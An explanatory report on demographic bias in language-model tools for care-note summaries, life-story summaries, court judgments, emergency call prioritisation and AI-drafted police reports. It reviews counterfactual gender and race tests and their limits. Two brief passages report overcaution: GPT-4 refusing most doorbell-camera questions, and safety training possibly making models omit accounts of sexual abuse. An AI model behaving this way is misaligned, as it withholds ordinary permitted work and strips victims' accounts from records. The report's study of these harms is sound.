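The form a social worker fills in when assessing someone's care needs includes a "pen portrait" of the person. Rickman started with records from 2010 to 2020 on 3,046 older people and kept portraits of 200 to 500 words. He removed duplicates and any portrait that would describe a different situation if the sex changed, such as one mentioning a mastectomy. He then used Meta's Llama 3 to correct the spelling of each portrait and rewrite it for the other sex. He discarded pairs whose two versions differed in the number of sentences or words. That left 617 pairs, 361 originally about women and 256 about men.

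The four models were Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both released in 2024, and Google's T5 and Meta's BART, both from 2019. Each model summarised every version once at each of six length settings, which gave 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries. Rickman judged the models by counterfactual fairness. The two versions of each portrait contained the same facts, so any consistent difference between their summaries had to come from the model.

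To find such differences, Rickman counted words on four themes. The table shows the totals for the two newer models.

| Words about | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
| Subjective judgments, such as "rude" | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

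Gemma used about 5% more physical-health terms and 8% more mental-health terms for men than for women. Llama 3's totals were nearly equal for men and women, and Rickman found no significant gender difference in its summaries on any measure.

Gemma's word choice differed more between men and women. It used "unable" 373 times about men and 276 times about women, "complex" 167 times about men and 105 about women, and "disabled" 18 times about men and once about a woman. It used "despite" more often about women, 753 times compared with 478 for men, often in sentences about how well a woman was coping.

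In one pair, both summaries described an 84-year-old who lived alone. Gemma wrote that the man "has a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility", but that the woman, "despite her limitations", "is independent and able to maintain her personal care". In another pair, the man's summary described how he went to hospital after a fall and was treated for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19. The woman's summary called these conditions "health complications". A care manager who read only these summaries would probably give the men priority.

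Rickman chose these examples to illustrate the problem, and the average difference is much smaller. Gemma wrote 3,702 summaries for each sex. The men's summaries contained an average of 4.1 physical-health terms and the women's 3.9, a gap of about one term in every five or six summaries. In a few pairs, the woman's summary could still have left out most of her diagnoses.

#### Left out, not made up

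If a man's summary mentions dementia and the woman's doesn't, the model may have left it out of hers or invented it in his. To find out which, Rickman checked all the summaries for 54 medical terms that the original notes didn't contain. In about 1.6 million checks, he found 18 invented terms, 11 for women and 7 for men. Most of those checks were unlikely to find an invented term, since few models would add an unrelated disease to a note about a broken hip, but the rate was also low per summary, at about one in 1,600. Invented diagnoses therefore can't explain Gemma's gap, and Rickman concluded that it came mainly from omissions in the women's summaries.

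The check covered only medical terms, so it could not show, for instance, whether the 84-year-old woman's notes supported the word "independent". Some of the difference in tone may still be invented.

Part of the gap may come from how Gemma began its summaries. It used the word "text" 5,042 times in women's summaries and 2,726 times in men's, because it more often began a woman's summary by describing the document, as in "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs". A summary in this style can state that the notes cover mobility but leave out that she can't walk. The style also leaves less room for details when the summary has to be short. However, the difference in tone between men's and women's summaries didn't clearly depend on the length setting, so lack of space is probably not the whole explanation.

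#### How far to trust it

The finding that Gemma treated men and women differently is fairly solid. The same procedure found no difference for Llama 3, so a fault in the method probably didn't produce Gemma's gap. (Llama 3 had also written the swapped versions, which may have helped it treat them alike.) Rickman repeated the work on about 400 invented case notes and again found a gap for Gemma and none for Llama 3. The significance tests on the themes overstate the strength of the evidence because they count every word separately, even though six summaries of the same note repeat much of the same material. Rickman's tests on individual words accounted for this repetition.

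The measures of tone deserve less weight. Rickman tried three programs that score how positive a sentence is, and dropped one because it gave different scores to the male and female versions of the original notes. Scores from the other two were barely correlated (0.09), and one rated longer summaries as more positive while the other rated them as more negative. Both, however, rated Gemma's summaries of women as more positive than its summaries of men. In a care record, this probably disadvantages the women, since a more positive summary tends to mention fewer problems.

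The study also covers few of the models that public bodies might use. The versions of Gemma and Llama 3 that Rickman tested were small enough to run on a consumer graphics card. Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women's health care* reports that Google replied that Gemma was by then in its third generation. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* notes that it is unclear which models councils have bought. Rickman mentions other research that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia content, so a model that does well on care notes may do worse on other kinds of text.

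He also did not observe any care decisions. He argues that a manager who reads "complex medical history" may act faster, and that a later visit in person probably wouldn't completely undo the first impression. That is plausible, but the study measured only differences in how people were described (representational harm) and inferred differences in the care they would receive (allocational harm).

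It is also unclear whether this is inherited bias. The difference came from Gemma, but nobody has traced it to anything the model learned from the web. Meta and Google both trained their models on very large collections of text, and only Google's showed a gap, so the developers' other choices must matter too.

### Why omissions are hard to catch

Researchers distinguish inclusion bias, in which summaries cover different facts for different groups, from linguistic bias, in which they cover the same facts in different words. Gemma showed both. It described a man as "unable to receive chemotherapy" but wrote that chemotherapy was "not recommended" for a woman, a difference in wording that also changes the meaning. It mentioned a neck fracture in a man's summary but omitted it from the woman's.

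Inclusion bias can survive a careful check for errors, because every sentence in the summary may be true. Two standard measures show why:

precision = statements in the summary that the record supports / all statements in the summary

recall = key facts that reach the summary / all key facts in the record

Suppose a record contains ten key facts. The man's summary includes six of them, the woman's includes five, and neither contains an error. Precision is 100% for both, so anyone who checks each sentence against the record will approve both summaries. Recall is 60% for the man's summary and 50% for the woman's. To notice this difference, a reader would have to search the whole record for missing facts, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

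Buyers of police tools tend to ask about invented content first, for good reason, but a tool that rarely invents content may still leave things out. Participants at the workshop run by Jorgensen and colleagues proposed checks for summarising tools that included hallucination rates, on which Gemma would have done well, as well as data traceability and retrieval accuracy.

### Life stories

Police interviews are longer and less orderly than care notes, and they record the person's own words rather than what a professional chose to include. The closest test on that kind of material is *Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian and colleagues, 2026), which used psychologists' recorded interviews with Americans about their lives. It took the part in which people describe their life as if it were the chapters of a book. The 154 accounts averaged about 3,500 words. Of the people interviewed, 64% were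 women; 43% were Black and the rest were white.

Three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 7B, summarised each account five times. (The number before the B is how many billions of internal numbers the model has.) The models were prompted to focus on how the person finds meaning in life and to list the person's core values.

The accounts came from different people, so they weren't counterfactual pairs, and a difference between groups could reflect differences in their lives. To reduce this problem, the researchers measured how much each summary changed the interview, for example in how positive the words were, and compared those changes between groups. The summaries increased white men's apparent competence the most. All three models made Black men seem warmer than their own words had. Qwen's summaries of Black men differed more in meaning from the interviews than its summaries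 of any other group.

In a second experiment, the researchers added a sentence to the prompt saying, for instance, that the speaker was a Black man. All three models then listed self-awareness or growth less often among Black men's values. Llama 3.1 8B listed hard work more often for white men and less often for white women. This experiment is more relevant to police work, where a form often states a person's ethnicity. But the prompt always gave the speaker's true group, so the study doesn't show what the models would have written about the same life with a different label. The researchers tested many attributes, so some of the differences could be due to chance. They also say the shifts were often small and some of the models may still be good enough to use.

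#### What expert readers noticed

Three psychology students who already worked with the interviews read eight of them in full, two each from Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and then judged the summaries. The students scored them from 1 to 4 on accuracy and on how competent the speaker seemed, and marked any stereotypes.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
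| Accuracy: Black, white | 2.92, 3.33 | 2.88, 2.54 | 2.71, 2.71 |
| Accuracy: women, men | 3.54, 2.71 | 2.96, 2.46 | 2.92, 2.50 |
| Competence: Black, white | 2.79, 3.67 | 3.33, 3.46 | 2.96, 2.92 |
| Racial stereotypes: Black, white | 21%, 0% | 8%, 0% | 21%, 0% |
| Gender stereotypes: women, men | 8%, 33% | 8%, 25% | 12%, 33% |

The readers found racial stereotypes only in summaries of Black people's lives. In one interview, a Black speaker described growing up in Black communities with few good experiences of white people, and a model summarised this as "hatred for white people". If a model summarised a suspect's interview this way, a prosecutor might take the summary as evidence of a racist motive.

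More surprisingly, the readers found more gender stereotypes about men than about women, and rated men's summaries as less accurate for all three models. But each row compares only four people with four others, so one man with an unusually complicated life could lower the men's scores. The readers also gave the same rating only 58% of the time.

Subbiah and colleagues suggest that larger models may bring more bias to this work, since the readers found racial stereotypes in 10% of the summaries by the larger Llama and 4% of those by the smaller one. The evidence is very thin, because it comes from eight interviews, the two Llamas belong to different releases, and both are far smaller than the models behind most commercial assistants. The researchers couldn't test those models because the interviews were too private to send to an outside company. Still, the readers also rated the larger Llama's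 summaries as the most accurate, which gives some reason not to assume that a better summariser is a fairer one.

#### Missing deaths and missing abuse

In their written comments, the readers repeatedly pointed out that the models had skipped or understated the worst events in people's lives. Summaries of one interview consistently left out the death of the speaker's brother. Another summary mentioned a father's murder only in passing. One woman had spoken at length about being molested as a child, but the summary didn't mention it.

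The study's automatic measures couldn't have caught this, because its scores for wording and meaning were versions of precision, which checks what is in the summary against the interview but doesn't penalise omissions. The researchers had also planned to ask the readers about omissions directly, but a misunderstanding about which part of the interview the models had summarised spoiled those answers. The finding therefore rests on comments, and nobody knows how often it happens.

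Subbiah and colleagues think the summaries may omit abuse because of safety training. This post-training discourages models from writing offensive things, and it may also make them drop accounts of sexual violence. Calder and colleagues describe a similar risk in police work, where a model's safeguards could remove swearing from a transcript or summary. The exact words sometimes matter legally, such as when they show what a suspect said on arrest.

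An omission of this kind could harm women more than men even if the model had no gender bias. Suppose a model leaves sexual abuse out of every summary, whoever the victim is. A test with counterfactual pairs would show no gap, because the abuse would be missing from both versions. But most people who report sexual offences are women, so most of the affected files would be theirs. Because this harm wouldn't come from inherited bias, a force that tested only for inherited bias would miss it.

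### An early test on court judgments

*Questioning Biases in Case Judgment Summaries* (Deroy and Maity, 2023) was the first attempt to look for this kind of bias in legal summaries, and used older models and a cruder method. Deroy and Maity had two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Text-Davinci-003, and several specialist legal models summarise judgments of the UK and Indian supreme courts, then counted words in the judgments and the summaries.

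With one prompt, GPT-3.5's summaries of UK judgments contained 5.4% as many male words as the judgments and 6.3% as many female words. Summaries by human experts contained about 9.1% as many of each. Deroy and Maity call GPT-3.5's difference a slight bias towards female words. It's hard to say whether it is a bias at all, since a summary of an equal-pay case has more reason to mention women than a summary of a tax case. Separating the model's bias from the content of the cases would require pairs of judgments that differ only in the gender of the people involved.

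The judgments contained too few racial terms to test anything, with 18 for Black people and 8 for white people in the UK set. The counts for crimes against women were also small, but they show how much a prompt can matter. "Domestic violence" appeared 30 times in the UK judgments and never in the human experts' summaries. It appeared six times in GPT-3.5's summaries when the prompt asked for a set number of words, and once when the prompt was "TL;DR", internet slang for a short summary.

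The study's clearest result is that LegLED, a legal model trained on American court documents and press releases about litigation, wrote "United States" more often than other models did, even when summarising British and Indian judgments. It did so less often after further training on UK judgments. In one summary, the office of the Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary "to-day announced" a conclusion about discrimination, much as an American agency might announce a lawsuit. The phrase doesn't affect anyone's rights, but it shows that patterns from a model's training text can appear in its summary of an official record. None of the studies of sex or race shows such a clear link to the training text.

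### Tools already in use

British public bodies have started using language models to summarise interviews and meetings on a large scale, with little published testing for bias. In asylum cases, officials read interview transcripts that can exceed 50 pages. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot of a tool that summarises them. The tool saved 23 minutes per case. Specialists read every summary before officials could use it and rejected 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Six of the 26 officials who answered a survey (23%) weren't fully confident in the summaries.

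The evaluation found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality. The Home Office said the numbers for other groups were too small for a full test. Its reviewers also found that decisions made with the tool were similar in quality to those made without it. This suggests that the tool has no large effect on quality, but a pilot with 334 cases could miss a small one.

The campaigners at Open Rights Group point out in *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) that nobody has published a breakdown of the rejected summaries by nationality or language. An average can hide large differences between groups. If four in five applicants came from groups with a 6% error rate, and the rest from groups with a 21% rate, the overall rate would still be 9%.

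*AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) reports that the asylum tool uses GPT-4o, a general commercial model of the kind that police tools probably also rely on. The minister Alex Norris told Parliament in a written answer, *Asylum* (2026), that the tool became operational on 27 April 2026. He said that, as safeguards, officials must read all the evidence before deciding a claim and the department regularly checks the quality of interviews and decisions.

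Probation has gone further. The Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer* says that a tool called Justice Transcribe, available to more than 12,000 probation officers, summarised over 1.5 million meetings in just under a year. It also reports less paperwork and better records. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, interviewed 39 social workers from 17 councils about similar tools. Many were pleased with the time saved, but the institute found the councils' approach to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch", according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* draws many parallels with probation and highlights the warning that such tools create new ways to misrepresent people's experiences in official records.

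These evaluations can't show whether the tools have a problem like Gemma's, because they measure time saved rather than whether the tools treat groups alike. The same gap exists across the justice system. *AI rollout in UK justice system is outpacing scrutiny, new report warns*, from St John's College, Cambridge, says that dozens of tools are live and only seven have any public evaluation. Few of the evaluations examine whom a tool might disadvantage.

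### From care notes to police files

Police may soon routinely use AI to write summaries too. *Artificial Intelligence in Probation* (McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Leveson Review of the criminal courts recommends that police and prosecutors use AI to summarise case files. The paper adds that this could reduce what a probation officer knows when writing a report to help a judge decide on a sentence. A fact left out of the police summary might therefore also be missing at charging and sentencing, and each reader would have less reason to suspect a gap.

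The most important summary in England and Wales is probably the MG5, a police form that sets out the case before the charging decision. Calder and colleagues say that it forms the basis of the prosecution if the defendant pleads guilty. They also list as a risk that police summaries may differ in emphasis for men and women, but the evidence they cite comes from health-care records.

Some of what Rickman found should also apply to police records. In both settings, a model shortens a professional's notes about a vulnerable person, leaving out some details, and someone then uses the summary to decide how urgent the case is. Both kinds of record describe injuries, illness, drinking and state of mind. If a model like Gemma described a woman's fracture as "healthcare needs" when summarizing an assault file, the case would look weaker than it was. Calder and colleagues warn that a weakened case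 could lead to a lesser charge or to none.

It is much less certain which sex would be harmed. In a care file, more words about illness probably lead to more help, so Gemma's summaries favoured men. In a police file on a suspect, more words about mental illness might lead an officer to arrange support for him or to treat him as dangerous. Calling an 84-year-old woman "independent" in a summary could leave her without a carer, while the same word might make a female suspect seem more responsible for what she did. Even if a police tool had exactly the same 5% gap as Gemma, that wouldn't show which sex was worse off.

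Police files also usually involve several people. A care note has one subject, so swapping the sex is simple. A summary of an assault has to divide its space between a victim, a suspect and perhaps three witnesses, and a model could shorten one person's account because of who another person is. Rickman's design can't detect that. He also didn't vary race, and the people in his records had an average age of 82, while stereotypes about crime mostly concern young men. The life-story study covered race, but its prompt was about what gives a person's life meaning, which police are unlikely to ask about when summarizing a case file.

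Rickman removed every note that mentioned domestic violence, because a man hit by his wife and a woman hit by her husband may not be in comparable situations, even if the words match. This was sensible and mattered little for a test of care summaries, but it is the biggest limitation for police purposes. Domestic abuse is a large part of police work, and it is also where a stereotype about the sexes could most obviously affect a summary. In the partner-violence study, GPT and Grok were less likely to recognise abuse when a woman did it to a man. A summary could reflect that stereotype by leaving out an earlier threat or by calling an assault an argument. The 617 pairs can't show whether that happens, so the gap in domestic abuse files could be much larger than Gemma's modest average, or smaller.

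A police force could test this without asking whether the two situations are truly equivalent. Experienced investigators would first read a set of real domestic abuse files and list the facts that any summary must contain, whatever the sex of the victim or suspect, such as an injury, a weapon, an attempt to strangle or a child in the room. The tester would then write four versions of each file, one for each combination of male or female victim and suspect, and count how many of the listed facts each summary included.

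## Emergency calls and the decision to send police

A tool that sorts emergency calls has its effect before the police are involved, when someone must decide whether to send officers and how quickly. In the United States, call-takers and dispatchers at 911 centres make that decision about situations they can't see. According to the Policing Project's *Rethinking Response Part One*, calls that are neither medical nor about a fire often go to the police by default. In the main test of language models on this task, a person's race, sex or religion noticeably affected the models' output when the danger was unclear, but made almost no difference when violence was under way.

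### Fifteen pairs of calls

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* that they found no earlier systematic test of this kind. They wrote 15 short emergency calls, each in two versions that differed in one demographic cue. They gave both versions to 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, in English and Mandarin, 30 times in each language, and collected 19,800 answers in total.

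Each answer was a single word from a scale based on the Police Priority Dispatch System, which call centres across the United States use.

| Level | Score | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| ECHO | 5 | Specific immediate dangers that need specially trained staff |
| DELTA | 4 | Crimes in progress or just over, and violent people or events |
| BRAVO | 3 | Past crimes, minor hazards and possible dangers that nobody witnessed |
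| ALPHA | 2 | Routine reports and follow-up |
| OMEGA | 1 | Matters that need no officer |

In one call, someone reports that a man has left a backpack at a subway station and walked away quickly. One version includes a sign that he is Muslim, and the other does not mention religion. Across the study, the signs were a turban, a hijab, a kufi cap or a Muslim name. The researchers instructed the models to judge only by the incident and any immediate danger. They also added a randomly chosen opening and closing to each call, such as "Hello, yes, okay" and "That is everything I have", and used the same phrases in both versions.

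ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, had a paired gap (the average score with the cue minus the average without it) of +0.967 on the English backpack call. A model would get that gap if, for example, it answered BRAVO all 30 times without the cue and DELTA 29 of 30 times with it. The average gap across all 11 models was +0.385. Nine models gave the call a higher priority when the man seemed Muslim, and one gave it a lower priority.

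Guey and colleagues compared calls by the average size of the gaps, ignoring their direction. The average was 0.015 of a level for the six calls about violence in progress (two hostage situations, two assaults, a stabbing and a street fight) and 0.207 for the other nine. All 34 cases in which a model's gap reached half a level came from those nine calls.

The average by cue was 0.193 for Muslim appearance, 0.117 for gender and 0.082 for race. The researchers tested each cue on different calls, so these averages don't show that the models are more prejudiced against Muslims than against Black people. A call about a backpack left in a station may be easier to reclassify than one about a stolen bicycle.

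Even when the models agreed about a violent call, they could be wrong. They rated the office hostage call DELTA, but the researchers had written it as an example of ECHO.

### Why the unclear calls move

The way a model picks an answer helps explain the pattern. The researchers set the temperature to zero, which makes a model give its most likely answer. Suppose it is choosing between BRAVO and DELTA, and a description of the suspect multiplies the odds of DELTA by 1.2. If the call is ambiguous and DELTA starts with a probability of 48%, the description raises it to 53%, which moves the call up a whole level. If the call is about a stabbing and DELTA starts at 98%, the description raises it to 98.3% and the answer stays the same.

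The tiny gaps for violent calls may therefore hide a bias, as in the test with biographies of professors and nurses. This hardly matters for a tool that only assigns a priority level, but it would matter for one that also describes the incident in writing for the officers, because a slight bias can affect the choice of words even when the priority is obvious.

People also find these calls harder. Guey and colleagues cite a 2021 study of 515,155 police calls, in which dispatchers accurately classified 93% of incidents in progress and 83% of others. They add evidence that language models' responses to unclear calls vary partly with how the person involved is described.

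### Which way the priority moved

The two cues did not always raise the priority, which suggests that the models were not simply applying stereotypes of dangerous Muslims and Black men. The table gives the average gap across the 11 models, where a plus sign means a higher priority with the cue.

| Call | Cue | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man leaves a backpack at a subway station | Muslim appearance | +0.385 | +0.227 |
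| Man with a backpack stands near a monument for 30 minutes | Muslim appearance | −0.233 | −0.261 |
| Drunk man harasses people outside a bar | "Black man" | +0.116 | +0.062 |
| Man follows the caller home | "Black man" | −0.220 | −0.110 |
| Stranger follows the caller home | Woman rather than man followed | +0.267 | +0.368 |
| Neighbour has bruises after a night of screaming | Woman rather than man bruised | +0.091 | +0.202 |

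Gender had the most consistent effect. In the English call about a stranger following someone home, six models assigned a higher priority if the victim was a woman, and none assigned a lower one. That could reflect a stereotype that women are helpless, or a reasonable judgment that a woman in this situation is in more danger. The study has no correct answers to compare with, so it can't show which. The priority hardly changed when a woman rather than a man took hostages at a gym, so the models did not treat female attackers as harmless.

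The models also differed widely from one another. Claude's gap for the man at the monument was −1.667 in English and −2.000 in Mandarin, the largest in the study. Its English gap accounts for about two-thirds of the English average in the table. In Mandarin, Claude and DeepSeek together account for more than the whole average, so the other nine models combined must have leaned slightly the other way. Llama 4 Maverick's answers barely changed with any of the cues. Its average gap was 0.033, compared with 0.269 for DeepSeek. A police force buys one tool, usually built on one model, so the average of 11 models is a poor guide to how that tool will behave.

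In Mandarin, the average gender gap was about twice as large as in English, and the average race gap was about half as large. Some American call centres, including the one in Orleans Parish, Louisiana, already use AI to translate calls in real time, according to the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025). A bias test in English alone might not show how a tool treats callers who speak another language.

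The lower priority given to calls about a Black man following someone resembles the overcorrection in hiring tests. Guey and colleagues mention overcorrection as a possible cause but couldn't test it. Whatever the cause, the caller would get a slower response because of the suspect's race.

Human dispatchers seem to err in the opposite direction. *Coding Bias* (Pandey, 2024), a preliminary draft, examined calls in Columbus, Ohio, that might involve a gun. It compared calls from the same police precinct that had similar written summaries. In domestic conflicts with a gun threat, call-takers were 9.6 percentage points more likely to use the code "person with a gun", instead of a milder one such as "domestic dispute", if the person involved was not white. The method may miss some of the bias because the call-takers also wrote the summaries. If they described the same behaviour as more threatening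 when the person was Black, the two calls would no longer count as similar.

A police force choosing between staff and software therefore can't assume the staff are neutral. But the two studies use different scales and different kinds of call, so they don't show whether staff or software would treat people more equally.

### Who loses when the priority changes

A lower priority may benefit a suspect from a group that the police treat with too much suspicion, but the caller may wait longer. Columbus aims to send officers immediately to calls at the two most urgent levels, within 30 minutes at the third and within 60 minutes at the fourth. Calls at the fifth level can wait until the end of the shift. Pandey cites research that links faster responses to fewer injured victims and more solved crimes.

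Columbus uses a different scale from the experiment's, but its targets give a rough idea of how a lower priority could affect callers. Suppose a tool moved 22 of every 100 such calls from the third level to the fourth, an average drop of 0.22. The target for those 22 callers would double to an hour, while the target for the other 78 would not change. If people are more often victimized by someone of their own race, many of those who waited longer for help because the suspect was Black would also be Black.

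A higher priority carries different risks, mostly for the suspect. In Columbus, the code for a person with a gun brings at least two officers, a sergeant and a helicopter. When officers can't see whether someone is armed, they rely on what the dispatcher tells them, and a study that Pandey cites found that they made more shooting errors when that information was wrong. In 2014, police in Cleveland shot and killed Tamir Rice, who was 12, after a call that staff are believed to have mishandled.

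For each kind of call, a tester would therefore have to decide separately for the caller, the victim and the suspect whether a gap does harm.

### Weaknesses of the test

The control for race was a man with no racial description, rather than a white man. The gap of −0.220 could therefore be the effect of the word "Black", of mentioning any race, or of adding any description. A description can also be a fair reason to raise the priority, because it gives officers someone to look for. The calls about Muslim appearance have the same problem, and a turban may also suggest a Sikh rather than a Muslim. The gender calls are better designed because they compare a woman with a man.

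A third version of each call, with an irrelevant detail such as a green coat, would have shown whether any change in wording has a similar effect. If it does, that could explain why mentioning Muslim appearance raised the priority of one call and lowered that of another. But it wouldn't explain the backpack call well, because nine of the 11 models changed its priority in the same direction.

The study also has fewer than 19,800 independent answers. The 30 repeats of each version used only ten combinations of opening and closing phrases, three times each. At a temperature of zero, a model should give nearly the same answer each time it reads the same words, so the repeats aren't independent. The published significance tests treat them as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

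Counting each model once is a rough check that avoids this problem. On the English backpack call, nine models moved up and one moved down. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this lopsided would occur about 2% of the time. For the drunk man outside the bar, five models moved up and none moved down, which would happen about 6% of the time on the same assumption. The evidence for the racial gap at the bar is therefore weaker than its published significance level of 0.002 implies. This check still treats the models as independent, although developers train them on much of the same text.

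The biggest problem is that each scenario has only one script, which testing more models wouldn't solve. The researchers also invented all the calls. In a real call, the call-taker asks questions, and the answers may establish how dangerous the situation is before anyone sets a priority. Real transcripts also contain interruptions, transcription errors and the caller's own way of speaking. The study did not vary how callers speak, although the experiment with hypothetical convictions found that dialect alone can affect a model's decision about guilt.

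The cues did not include sexual orientation. Adding one word to the call about the bruised neighbour could have tested it, by identifying the person the neighbour lives with as a "boyfriend" or "girlfriend". There is no evidence on whether a model would send police more slowly to a gay couple.

### An earlier test with doorbell cameras

In *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (2024), Jain, Calacci and Wilson showed three models (GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet) still frames from 928 videos that owners of Amazon's Ring doorbell cameras had shared online in 2019. They asked each model whether a crime was happening and, separately, whether someone should call the police.

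The models' answers were often inconsistent. Gemini never answered that there was a crime, yet it recommended calling the police for about 45% of the videos. Paid reviewers had judged that 39% of the videos showed a theft or an attempted or actual break-in. When the reviewers saw no crime, Gemini recommended calling the police 38.5% of the time, Claude 43.0%, and GPT-4 11.9%. But GPT-4 refused to answer about four-fifths of the time, and the researchers excluded those refusals.

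None of the models recommended the police more often for people with darker skin. The neighbourhood did seem to matter, even though the researchers had not told the models where the videos came from. After the researchers allowed for the activity, the time of day and several other factors, GPT-4 and Gemini were less likely to recommend the police in places with more white residents. But among videos that showed a crime, Gemini recommended the police more often in mostly white neighbourhoods, 64.7% of the time compared with 51.8% elsewhere.

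These weren't counterfactual pairs. A street in a wealthy white suburb may differ from one in a poorer area in its lighting, fences or delivery drivers' uniforms, and the researchers could measure only some of those differences. Companies have since replaced all three models. The study is still a useful warning about choosing cues in advance, because a test that varied only skin colour would have found little. Jain and colleagues suspect that developers had worked on skin-colour bias because it was well known.

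### What police call centres use now

Police call centres have so far used AI mainly for less urgent calls. In the United States, Carey (2026) reports in *Survey* that 42% of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI. The 740 emergency communications staff who responded thought AI should start with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls.

Many centres have started with non-emergency calls. In San Diego, an AI agent answers the police non-emergency line and helps sort the calls, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It also transcribes 911 calls and can prompt dispatchers to ask certain questions. Callers can still reach a person on either line. In Lake County, Indiana, an AI call-taker named AVA handled more than 35,000 calls within months, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* (2026).

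Some tools also influence emergency calls while a person is handling them. According to Police1, Prepared, now sold by Axon, can identify the likely type of incident from a caller's words, often before the call-taker does, and steer the call-taker towards it. Axon's *Prepared AI* advertises triage that "prioritizes based on urgency". The company says more than 1,000 American agencies work with Prepared, but that figure doesn't show how many use it to rank calls. These on-screen suggestions resemble what Guey and colleagues tested, except that a dispatcher can overrule them.

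In Britain, the most widespread use is likely to be a system that redirects 101 calls that should go to a council or another service. The government announced it on 18 August in *AI to slash 101 wait times and free vital police time* (2026), after pilots in 15 forces, and Cumbria Police began using it the same day. The system compares the caller's reason for ringing with a list of likely reasons. The government calls it an "AI model" without specifying whether it is a language model. The 999 system is unchanged.

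Other forces are trying chatbots and voice agents. Staffordshire Police planned to test AI agents on its 101 line for callers who want information and are not reporting a crime, according to Digital Watch's *Staffordshire Police trials AI agents on its 101 line*. Cambridgeshire Police lets residents report some non-emergency crimes in a conversation with an AI, according to Elworthy (2026) in *Cambridgeshire Police launches AI crime reporting system*.

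Keeping AI away from emergencies is a sensible precaution against serious mistakes, but it does less to prevent unequal treatment. The models gave consistent answers about stabbings and hostage situations, which mostly reach human dispatchers anyway. Their answers varied with how a person was described in calls about someone hanging around or a neighbour with bruises, which people may well report on a non-emergency line.

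The British system has safeguards for such cases. Callers must confirm that it has understood them. It asks extra safety questions when their reasons for calling are broad or vague, and sends uncertain calls straight to the police. The Home Office and police also tested whether accents and phrasing affected its performance, and were satisfied that they didn't. The announcement gives no error rates, but even a low one would matter. About 16 million of the 20 million calls to 101 each year are meant for the police, so if the system covered all of them and got one in a thousand wrong, it would send 16,000 calls a year to the wrong service.

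The confirmation step works best when the system has misheard or misunderstood someone, and offers less protection when the caller doesn't know what is happening. The pilots diverted noise complaints, among other calls, and a person who rings about shouting next door may readily agree that it's a noise complaint when the shouting comes from an assault.

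## Police reports and statements drafted by AI

In hundreds of American police departments, a language model can now write the first draft of an officer's report. The strongest evidence of unequal treatment comes from an early step, turning speech into text, where programs make more mistakes with Black speakers than with white ones. There is far less evidence about the drafting itself. Axon tested its own tool, Draft One, for racial bias in 2024 and found no significant difference. Nobody outside the company seems to have published a test of whether AI-drafted police reports treat groups differently.

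### From recording to signed report

Draft One uses audio from an officer's body camera to draft police reports. When the officer stops recording, the camera uploads the audio and a speech recognition program transcribes it. Five minutes later, the officer can ask for a draft.

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the remaining steps. The officer selects one or more recordings, states the type of incident, the level of any charge and whether there was an arrest, and picks a length between about 200 and 800 words. The tool suggests details the officer could add by typing or speaking. A language model then writes the report, normally in the first person as the officer. The officer edits the draft, fills in the blanks the model has marked and types their name beneath a statement that the report is accurate.

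By default, Axon's Draft One won't draft reports about felonies or arrests, but departments can remove that limit. Axon executives said in 2024 that most departments using the tool had enabled it for all incidents, according to *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, a paper by Stanley (2024) for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU).

People can be treated unequally before any of this software runs, because the officer wears the camera and it picks up the officer's voice best. *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (2025), which describes a system for analysing body-camera footage, notes that this can make transcripts of civilians' speech less accurate. Axon advises officers in noisy places to repeat what people tell them, and to translate aloud if someone speaks another language. This will probably make the transcript more complete, but it will contain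 the officer's version of what the person said. If a deaf victim signs or a frightened one only nods, their answer won't appear in the transcript, so the report will include their account only if the officer adds it.

The choice of recordings also affects what a draft includes. Officers often separate a couple after a fight and talk to them in different rooms. By default, an officer can draft only from their own recordings, so the draft may contain one partner's account in detail and almost nothing from the other.

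The suggested details, which a model generates from the transcript, are a less obvious way for bias to enter. If the suggestions covered threatening behaviour more often when a suspect spoke African American English, officers would write more about it, and the slant would look like their own. Axon doesn't store what officers type or say at this stage, so it would be hard to find out later where a loaded word came from.

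In departments that also use Axon's records system, the draft uses what the officer has already entered in the report's other fields, which Axon recommends completing first. If those fields include the suspect's race and sex, the model may receive both even when nobody mentions them on the recording.

It isn't clear which language model now writes the drafts. Axon's undated product page lists GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023, but the May 2026 guide doesn't name a model. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper written mostly by Axon staff, reports that Axon designed the system so that the company could replace the language model or speech recogniser. Draft One may still run on GPT-4 Turbo, a close relative of the model that linked African American English with words like "suspicious" and "aggressive". If Axon has switched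 models, its 2024 bias tests may no longer apply.

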